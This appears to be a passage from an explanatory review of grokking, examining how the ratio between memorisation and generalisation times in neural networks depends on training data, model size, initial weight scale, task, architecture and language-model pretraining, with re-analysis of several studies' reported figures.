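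Truong and colleagues expect their delay formula to keep its form for other optimisers, such as Lion and Adafactor, but with a new value of κ, the correction for how fast V shrinks. They haven't tested this. If they are right, the new κ would change only the time after memorisation, and τ would also depend on how quickly the new optimiser memorises.

Prieto and colleagues, whose work the first-passage paper discusses, found that AdamW's gradient points largely in a direction that rescales the weights without changing the network's answers. Removing this part of the gradient might speed up grokking by leaving more of each step for changes that help the network generalise. If the rescaling occurs mainly after memorisation, removing it should lower τ as well as t_gen, but confirming that would require measuring both the memorisation and generalisation times.

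The size of a speed-up can also depend on the learning rate. Truong and colleagues describe experiments by Alper Yıldırım on addition modulo 113, in which restricting a transformer's internal signals to a fixed length, or making its attention uniform, made the model generalise sooner. The speed-up was about 22-fold at η = 0.0001 but about tenfold at η = 0.0006. These figures are based on when generalisation began, so they don't give the change in τ. With fixed-length signals and no weight decay, however, the plateau disappeared, which would put τ close to 1.

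## Training data, model size, initial weights and task

The two one-layer transformers of Truong and colleagues with ratios of about 2 and 15 differed in training fraction (50% and 40%) as well as batch size. Kataria's exponent for the training fraction implies that the difference in data would change t_gen by a factor of about 1.6, much less than the actual difference of about fifteenfold in epochs. But the same exponent gives a factor of 6.5 between networks trained on 20% and 50% of a table, which is as large as many of the effects researchers attribute to weight decay or the optimiser.

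### Training fraction

An exponent of −2.04 means that t_gen is roughly proportional to 1/D², so doubling the training fraction D divides t_gen by about four. Kataria found similar exponents for addition (−1.95) and division (−2.12).

Kataria's explanation is that each training example adds a constraint. A lookup table has to store every new answer separately, while the general rule already gives the right answer. For addition modulo 113, each answer takes about 6.8 bits to store. Training on 97% of the addition table instead of 30% therefore raises the amount to memorise from about 26,000 to 84,000 bits, but the rule stays the same size. This is plausible, but the sweep measures only when networks generalise, so it can't confirm the mechanism.

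The exponent also varies with weight decay and the amount of data. In Kataria's fit, data matter less when weight decay is strong. If the model uses natural logarithms centred on their averages, doubling the data divides t_gen by about 6 at λ = 0.1 and by less than 3 at λ = 3. The effect can be far steeper when data are barely sufficient. The slowdown that Power and colleagues found between 30% and 25% of the permutation table corresponds to an exponent of about −10.

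With still less data, networks may never generalise. *When Data Falls Short* describes earlier work on a critical data size, below which networks tend to memorise rather than generalise. A network that has already generalised can lose that ability if training continues on too small a dataset, an effect called "ungrokking". Below the critical size, a longer step budget wouldn't produce a t_gen, so treating such a run as censored would be misleading.

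Kataria didn't fit t_mem, so there is no matching exponent for τ. In the permutation experiments, t_mem hardly changed with the amount of data, so τ would have fallen almost as fast as t_gen. But τ stops falling once the training and test curves rise together.

More data can also slow generalisation, as So and colleagues found when they trained transformers to fill in DNA alignment tables. But on three-digit multiplication, extra examples first sped up generalisation and then made little difference. To find out why tasks differ, the researchers used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row of 0s and 1s updates according to its own value and those of its two neighbours.

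One of these rules, Rule 90, sets a cell to 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Across all possible rows, the value of one neighbour gives no information about the result. In a small random sample, one neighbour will happen to predict the result slightly better than chance, which gives the network something easy to learn first. These coincidences are weaker in a larger sample. When So and colleagues deliberately added such biases to the training data, networks generalised sooner on unbiased test data. Whether more data helps therefore depends partly on whether the task has easy partial patterns that remain in a large sample.

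### Model size

Larger networks tend to memorise and generalise sooner, so the effect of size on τ depends on which time falls faster. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* compares T_mem, the time a network needs to fit random data, with T_gen, the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% validation accuracy on modular division.

Two-layer transformers of many widths, trained on half the division table for ten primes from 97 to 139, fell into three size ranges. The smallest networks learned neither the training set nor the test set. Somewhat larger ones generalised without a delay, and the largest memorised the training set before generalising.

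The capacity to memorise the training answers wasn't enough to produce a delay. These transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight, so for p = 113 a network with about 55,000 weights can hold all the training answers. Judging by the trend across primes, however, a consistent delay starts at about 140,000 weights. The researchers propose that a network able to memorise the answers still won't do so first if it can learn the rule faster.

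Their measurements broadly support this. As networks grow, T_mem falls more steeply than T_gen, and the two curves cross. The primes ranked almost identically by the network size at the crossing and by the size at which delays began (a rank correlation of 0.988), although delays began at sizes about 32% below the crossing.

At the crossing, T_gen / T_mem = 1, so τ = 1 if memorising the real training set takes as long as memorising random data. At larger sizes τ should rise, and at smaller sizes it should stay near 1 rather than fall further, because a network that learns the rule first also gets the training answers right.

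The 32% offset corresponds to a large ratio of times because T_mem changes steeply with size. By the fitted formulas for p = 113, a network 32% smaller than the crossing takes more than three times as long to memorise random data as to generalise. Delays therefore begin at sizes where memorising random data is still much slower than generalising. One possible reason is that a partly learned rule helps the network fit the real training answers, as So and colleagues found on their alignment task, but can't help it fit random ones.

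### What counts as a delay in every seed

The researchers counted a delay as consistent only if it occurred in all ten seeds, but it could be as short as one epoch. For p = 97, the least delayed network of width 54 generalised two epochs after it memorised. By the formula for T_gen, a network of that size needs roughly 270 epochs to generalise, so its τ would be about 1.01. When a consistent delay first appears, it can therefore be much shorter than the long plateaus grokking is known for.

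The rule also depends on the number of seeds, because one undelayed run disqualifies a size. Using five seeds instead of ten changed the result for 76 of 1,736 combinations of size and prime.

The researchers' method of measuring training accuracy probably hides some short delays. They trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal signals. They recorded training accuracy with dropout on, before each update, and validation accuracy with dropout off, at the end of the epoch. On random data, measuring training accuracy with dropout off made memorisation appear two to fourteen times faster. If there is any such effect on the division task, the recorded t_mem is too late and τ is too low.

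Their formulas also predict that for primes above about 168, no network will have a consistent delay, whatever its size. The training set grows roughly with the square of the prime, so only a large network can memorise it quickly, and a network that large also generalises quickly. The prediction was roughly right, with five exceptions at primes between 173 and 191 and none at 193, 197 or 199. But at p = 197, eight of ten seeds of one network still had a delay of one or two epochs, so delays had become inconsistent but had not disappeared.

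Consistent delays reappeared when the training fraction was reduced. With 40% of the table for p = 197, they began at about 760,000 weights, and with 25% they began at about 107,000 (five seeds in each case). With 50%, no consistent delays appeared in networks of up to 10 million weights. Comparing two model sizes can therefore give opposite results at different training fractions.

### Where the size prediction weakened

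The researchers repeated the comparison while varying other settings. They counted each combination of prime and setting as one case, and could use a case only if they found both the crossing and the size at which delays began.

| What varied | Usable cases | Rank correlation | Delays began below the crossing by (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime only (main experiment) | 10 of 10 | 0.99 | 32% |
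| Training fraction | 14 of 25 | 0.98 | 43% |
| Weight decay | 19 of 42 | 0.81 | 63% |
| Learning rate | 6 of 25 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Initial weight scale | 5 of 15 | 0.70 | 27% |
| Depth | 2 of 25 | – | – |
| Addition instead of division | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 59% |
| Multiplication instead of division | 5 of 5 | 0.90 | 60% |

The crossing still ranks the cases fairly well in most rows, but the offset varies too much for the crossing to predict an actual size without recalibration. Weight decay is the clearest example, with delays beginning about 30% below the crossing in the one usable case at λ = 1 and about 78% below it at λ = 0.01. Adding the crossing didn't improve predictions that already used the prime and the weight decay. The same was true for the learning rate.

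The results for depth and initial scale are inconclusive. Many runs at small sizes ended before the researchers could tell whether there was a delay, so they couldn't identify the first size with a delay.

Size had a much weaker effect on t_gen in Kataria's sweep. Doubling the width divided t_gen by only 1.2, whereas the transformer formula implies a factor of more than four. Many of the transformers were close to the smallest size that could learn the task, where extra weights probably help most. Doubling the width makes each step take about four times as much computation, so in Kataria's networks it more than triples the computation needed to generalise.

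### Irrelevant inputs and the choice of test data

Miller and colleagues increased the relative grokking gap, m, by adding irrelevant random bits to their network's input strings, without changing the rule to be learned. The gap grew as they added more bits. This is probably because the extra bits make each training example easier to recognise individually, which helps the network memorise the examples but not learn the rule. They plotted m but not the memorisation and generalisation times used to calculate it, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from faster memorisation and how much from slower generalisation.

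They also increased the gap in the linear model of Levi and colleagues by bringing r, the number of input dimensions per training example, closer to 1. Near r = 1, the training examples barely determine some combinations of the weights, and the model learns these very slowly. Errors in those combinations have little effect on the training answers but a large effect on new ones. With η = 0.01, a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ and a threshold of 95% accuracy, the model's formulas give:

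| r | t_mem | t_gen | Difference | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 102,000 | 152,000 | 50,000 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 million | 13.7 million | 8.9 million | 2.8 |

The difference grows by a factor of almost 180, while m grows by a factor of less than four. Most of the longer delay is a general slowdown, which τ removes, but τ still increases because generalisation slows down more than memorisation.

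Miller and colleagues give their range of r as 1.003 to 1.1, which is hard to take literally. When r is above 1, there are more dimensions than examples, so some combinations of weights never change during training. The test error therefore can't fall to such a low tolerance. Their formula leaves out this permanent error. The trend holds for values of r just below 1.

The delay can also depend on which test examples the researchers choose. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) trained a model to separate two groups of points with a straight line. Accuracy reached 100% within about 100 epochs on test points from the same distribution as the training data, but it recovered only after about 100,000 epochs on points very close to the correct line.

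The model soon finds the right angle for the line but puts it slightly to one side. The size of this shift depends on the support vectors, the training points closest to the line. If one group has more of them, the line moves off centre and returns extremely slowly. An imbalance of about four to three was enough to delay recovery by two to three orders of magnitude. Vedantam and colleagues say that this isn't grokking in its usual form. The problem hardly arises in modular arithmetic, because the test set is usually all the rest of the table. For tasks without a finite table, a value of τ means little unless the paper also describes the test data.

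### The scale of the initial weights

Large initial weights can cause a delay even if the network never has to store its answers one by one. Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved for certain networks that t_gen grows as log(α) / λ, where α is the scale of the initial weights. They measured time continuously. In training steps, the formula becomes

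t_gen ≈ log(α) / (ηλ)

A network with very large weights can fit its training set by changing them only slightly. The formula gives the time weight decay then takes to shrink the weights from α to about 1, at which point the network starts to learn differently.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offered a more general explanation that doesn't depend on weight decay. In "lazy" training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model built on its random initial features, while in "rich" training the network changes those features. They argue that grokking happens when a network first fits its training set with the initial features, which suit the task poorly, and only later learns better ones.

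If this is right, anything that keeps a network lazy for longer should lengthen the delay. Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a larger constant, smaller weight changes are enough to fit the training set. In their two-layer network, the amount of feature learning depended on the constant multiplied by the square of the initial weight scale, so doubling the initial weights had about the same effect as quadrupling the output. Changing the output scale alone could also lengthen or remove the delay in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

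Multiplying the output also speeds up early training, which would raise τ simply by shortening t_mem. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by dividing the learning rate by the square of the constant to keep the early rate of learning the same. They measured the delay from the training and test losses and didn't report τ, but their design is well suited to measuring it. An experiment that scales up the initial weights without this correction changes both the memorisation time and the generalisation time.

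Kumar and colleagues also trained a small network on 90% of the table for addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network generalised late while its weight norm was increasing, so a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking. A falling norm can still control the delay in networks that use weight decay. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may help push a network out of lazy training.

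Later work supports the logarithm in settings where researchers can isolate it. In an experiment in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), researchers took a component of the weights that affected the model's answers on new data but none of its training answers, and multiplied it by a factor c partway through training. The onset of grokking shifted by log(c) divided by the component's decay rate, as the theory predicted.

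The decay rate depends on how the optimiser applies weight decay. With η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and a momentum of 0.95, the measured rate was about 0.0021 per step when the researchers added the weight penalty to the gradient, and 0.0001 when they applied it separately. Doubling the component would delay generalisation by about 330 steps in the first case and 6,900 in the second. The predicted delay can therefore differ twentyfold between two papers that give the same initial scale and λ.

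The logarithmic relationship holds only while the weights are free to shrink. When Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed, t_gen rose exponentially with the norm, at the same relative rate across several primes.

### The task itself

Sparse parity produced no delay in one set of experiments by Truong and colleagues but late generalisation in others, so a task's name does not reliably predict whether it produces grokking.

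Kumar and colleagues varied the task by changing only the labels, keeping the same random inputs and network design. The network generalised immediately when its initial features strongly represented the pattern in the labels, and it grokked when they represented the pattern less strongly. When they represented it very weakly, the network never generalised with that amount of data. The outcome seems to depend on how well the task matches the network's initial features and whether there are enough data to learn better ones.

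Modular addition and multiplication could be quite similar tasks for a network, because it receives numbers as arbitrary symbols in both. In the experiments of Manir and Rupa, a four-layer network had an average delay of 26,800 steps on addition and 24,800 on multiplication. The transformer's averages were further apart, at 50,800 and 35,200, but its individual runs also varied more.

### Transformers and simpler networks

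Manir and Rupa first estimated that the transformer's delay was 2.18 times as long as the four-layer network's. Much of that difference came from a poor choice of weight decay and learning rate for the transformer. After they corrected these settings, the factor fell to 1.11. They then tuned the weight decay for each network separately and got 1.90, which they treat as definitive.

They attribute the increase from 1.11 to 1.90 to the transformer's poor weight decay in the earlier comparison, but poor settings would have slowed the transformer and made the earlier ratio larger. The ratio rose because the four-layer network's average delay fell from 45,600 to 26,800 steps, while the transformer's was 50,800 both times. Even 1.90 is uncertain, because with five seeds per network and a standard deviation of 38,745 steps for the transformer, the difference between the averages is only about 1.4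 times its standard error.

Using τ changes the comparison again. Manir and Rupa list both times for each seed in two of their experiments, from which we can calculate the geometric mean of τ:

| Task | Network | Mean delay difference | Geometric mean of τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Transformer, λ = 1 | 50,800 | 17 |
| Addition | Four-layer, λ = 0.0005 | 45,600 | 24 |
| Multiplication | Transformer, λ = 5 | 35,200 | 17 |
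| Multiplication | Four-layer, λ = 0.001 | 24,800 | 13 |

On addition, the transformer has a larger difference between generalisation time and memorisation time but a smaller ratio, because three of its five seeds have a recorded t_mem of 4,000 steps instead of 2,000. The accuracy checks are too infrequent for the smaller ratio to be evidence that transformers grok less.

A much smaller design change, replacing the activation function GELU with ReLU, had a larger effect. In the four-layer network, it increased the average delay from 45,600 to 196,800 steps on addition and from 24,400 to 93,200 on multiplication. Manir and Rupa also report a 6.9-fold difference in delay between one GELU run and one ReLU run that generalised at nearly the same weight norm, but the GELU run had twice the weight decay. The ReLU run's delay was 3.3 times that of the GELU run with the same weight decay.

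### Language models and data seen only once

Language models learn by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, most of which they see only once. If every training example is new, accuracy on the next batch is accuracy on unseen data, so the training and test curves coincide and τ is 1 by construction. Kumar and colleagues say that unlimited data rules out grokking for the same reason. To get an informative ratio, researchers need a substitute for the training set.

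*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* tests grammar with sentence pairs, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". The model is right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. For each pair, the researchers identified the short phrase that contains the error and its context, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference". If either version appeared word for word in the training text, they counted the pair as exposed. They measured when accuracy reached 80% separately for the exposed pairs and the others.

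They trained a model with 60 million weights for 2,000 steps, with three seeds, and checked it every 100 steps. Exposed pairs generally reached the threshold first. The paper reports only the differences for each seed, but the median t_gen and the median difference give a rough τ for four of the five kinds of grammar in the main analysis:

| Kind of grammar | Difference in each seed | Median t_gen | Approximate τ |
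|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("this sketch") | 500, 200, 100 | 700 | 1.4 |
| Subject and verb ("Paula references") | 500, 300, 400 | 600 | 3 |
| Irregular past forms ("went", "gone") | 500, 600, 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Sentences with "there is" | 500, 400, 400 | 1,100 | 1.6 |

(In the fifth, another form of subject–verb agreement, the differences were 300 and 900 steps, and the third seed never reached the threshold on unexposed pairs.)

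These ratios are small and imprecise. Checks were 100 steps apart, so a recorded τ of 3 for subject–verb agreement could reflect a true value anywhere from 2.5 to 6. The ratios are probably also higher than is typical, because the researchers dropped a sixth kind of grammar that had no delay in any seed.

The choice of threshold matters more here than on modular arithmetic, because accuracy rises gradually. In one seed, accuracy on unexposed "there is" sentences reached 70% at step 800 and 80% at step 1,400, but never reached 85%.

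The larger problem is that the "memorisation time" may partly measure how well the model handles phrases it hasn't seen yet. The researchers counted a phrase as exposed if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have passed the 80% threshold before seeing some of the exposed phrases. These phrases also tend to contain more common words, which could make them easier even without memorisation. The researchers compared their results with random splits of the same sizes and showed that the number of pairs in each group doesn't explain the delay. To rule out word frequency as well, they would need to match exposed and unexposed pairs on how common their words are.

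They also trained models with 35 million and 130 million weights and found similar delays. The smaller model usually reached the threshold on unexposed pairs first, and they suggest that its limited capacity made it learn general patterns earlier. But its learning rate was twice the larger model's, which could explain the result just as well.

τ can still be calculated on such data, but it compares familiar phrases with unfamiliar ones. To make it closer to the ratio on modular arithmetic, researchers could insert a fixed set of sentences into the training text at known steps and test the model on those sentences and on matched held-out ones. Accuracy on the inserted sentences would show when the model had learned them, so t_mem would again refer to examples the model had seen.
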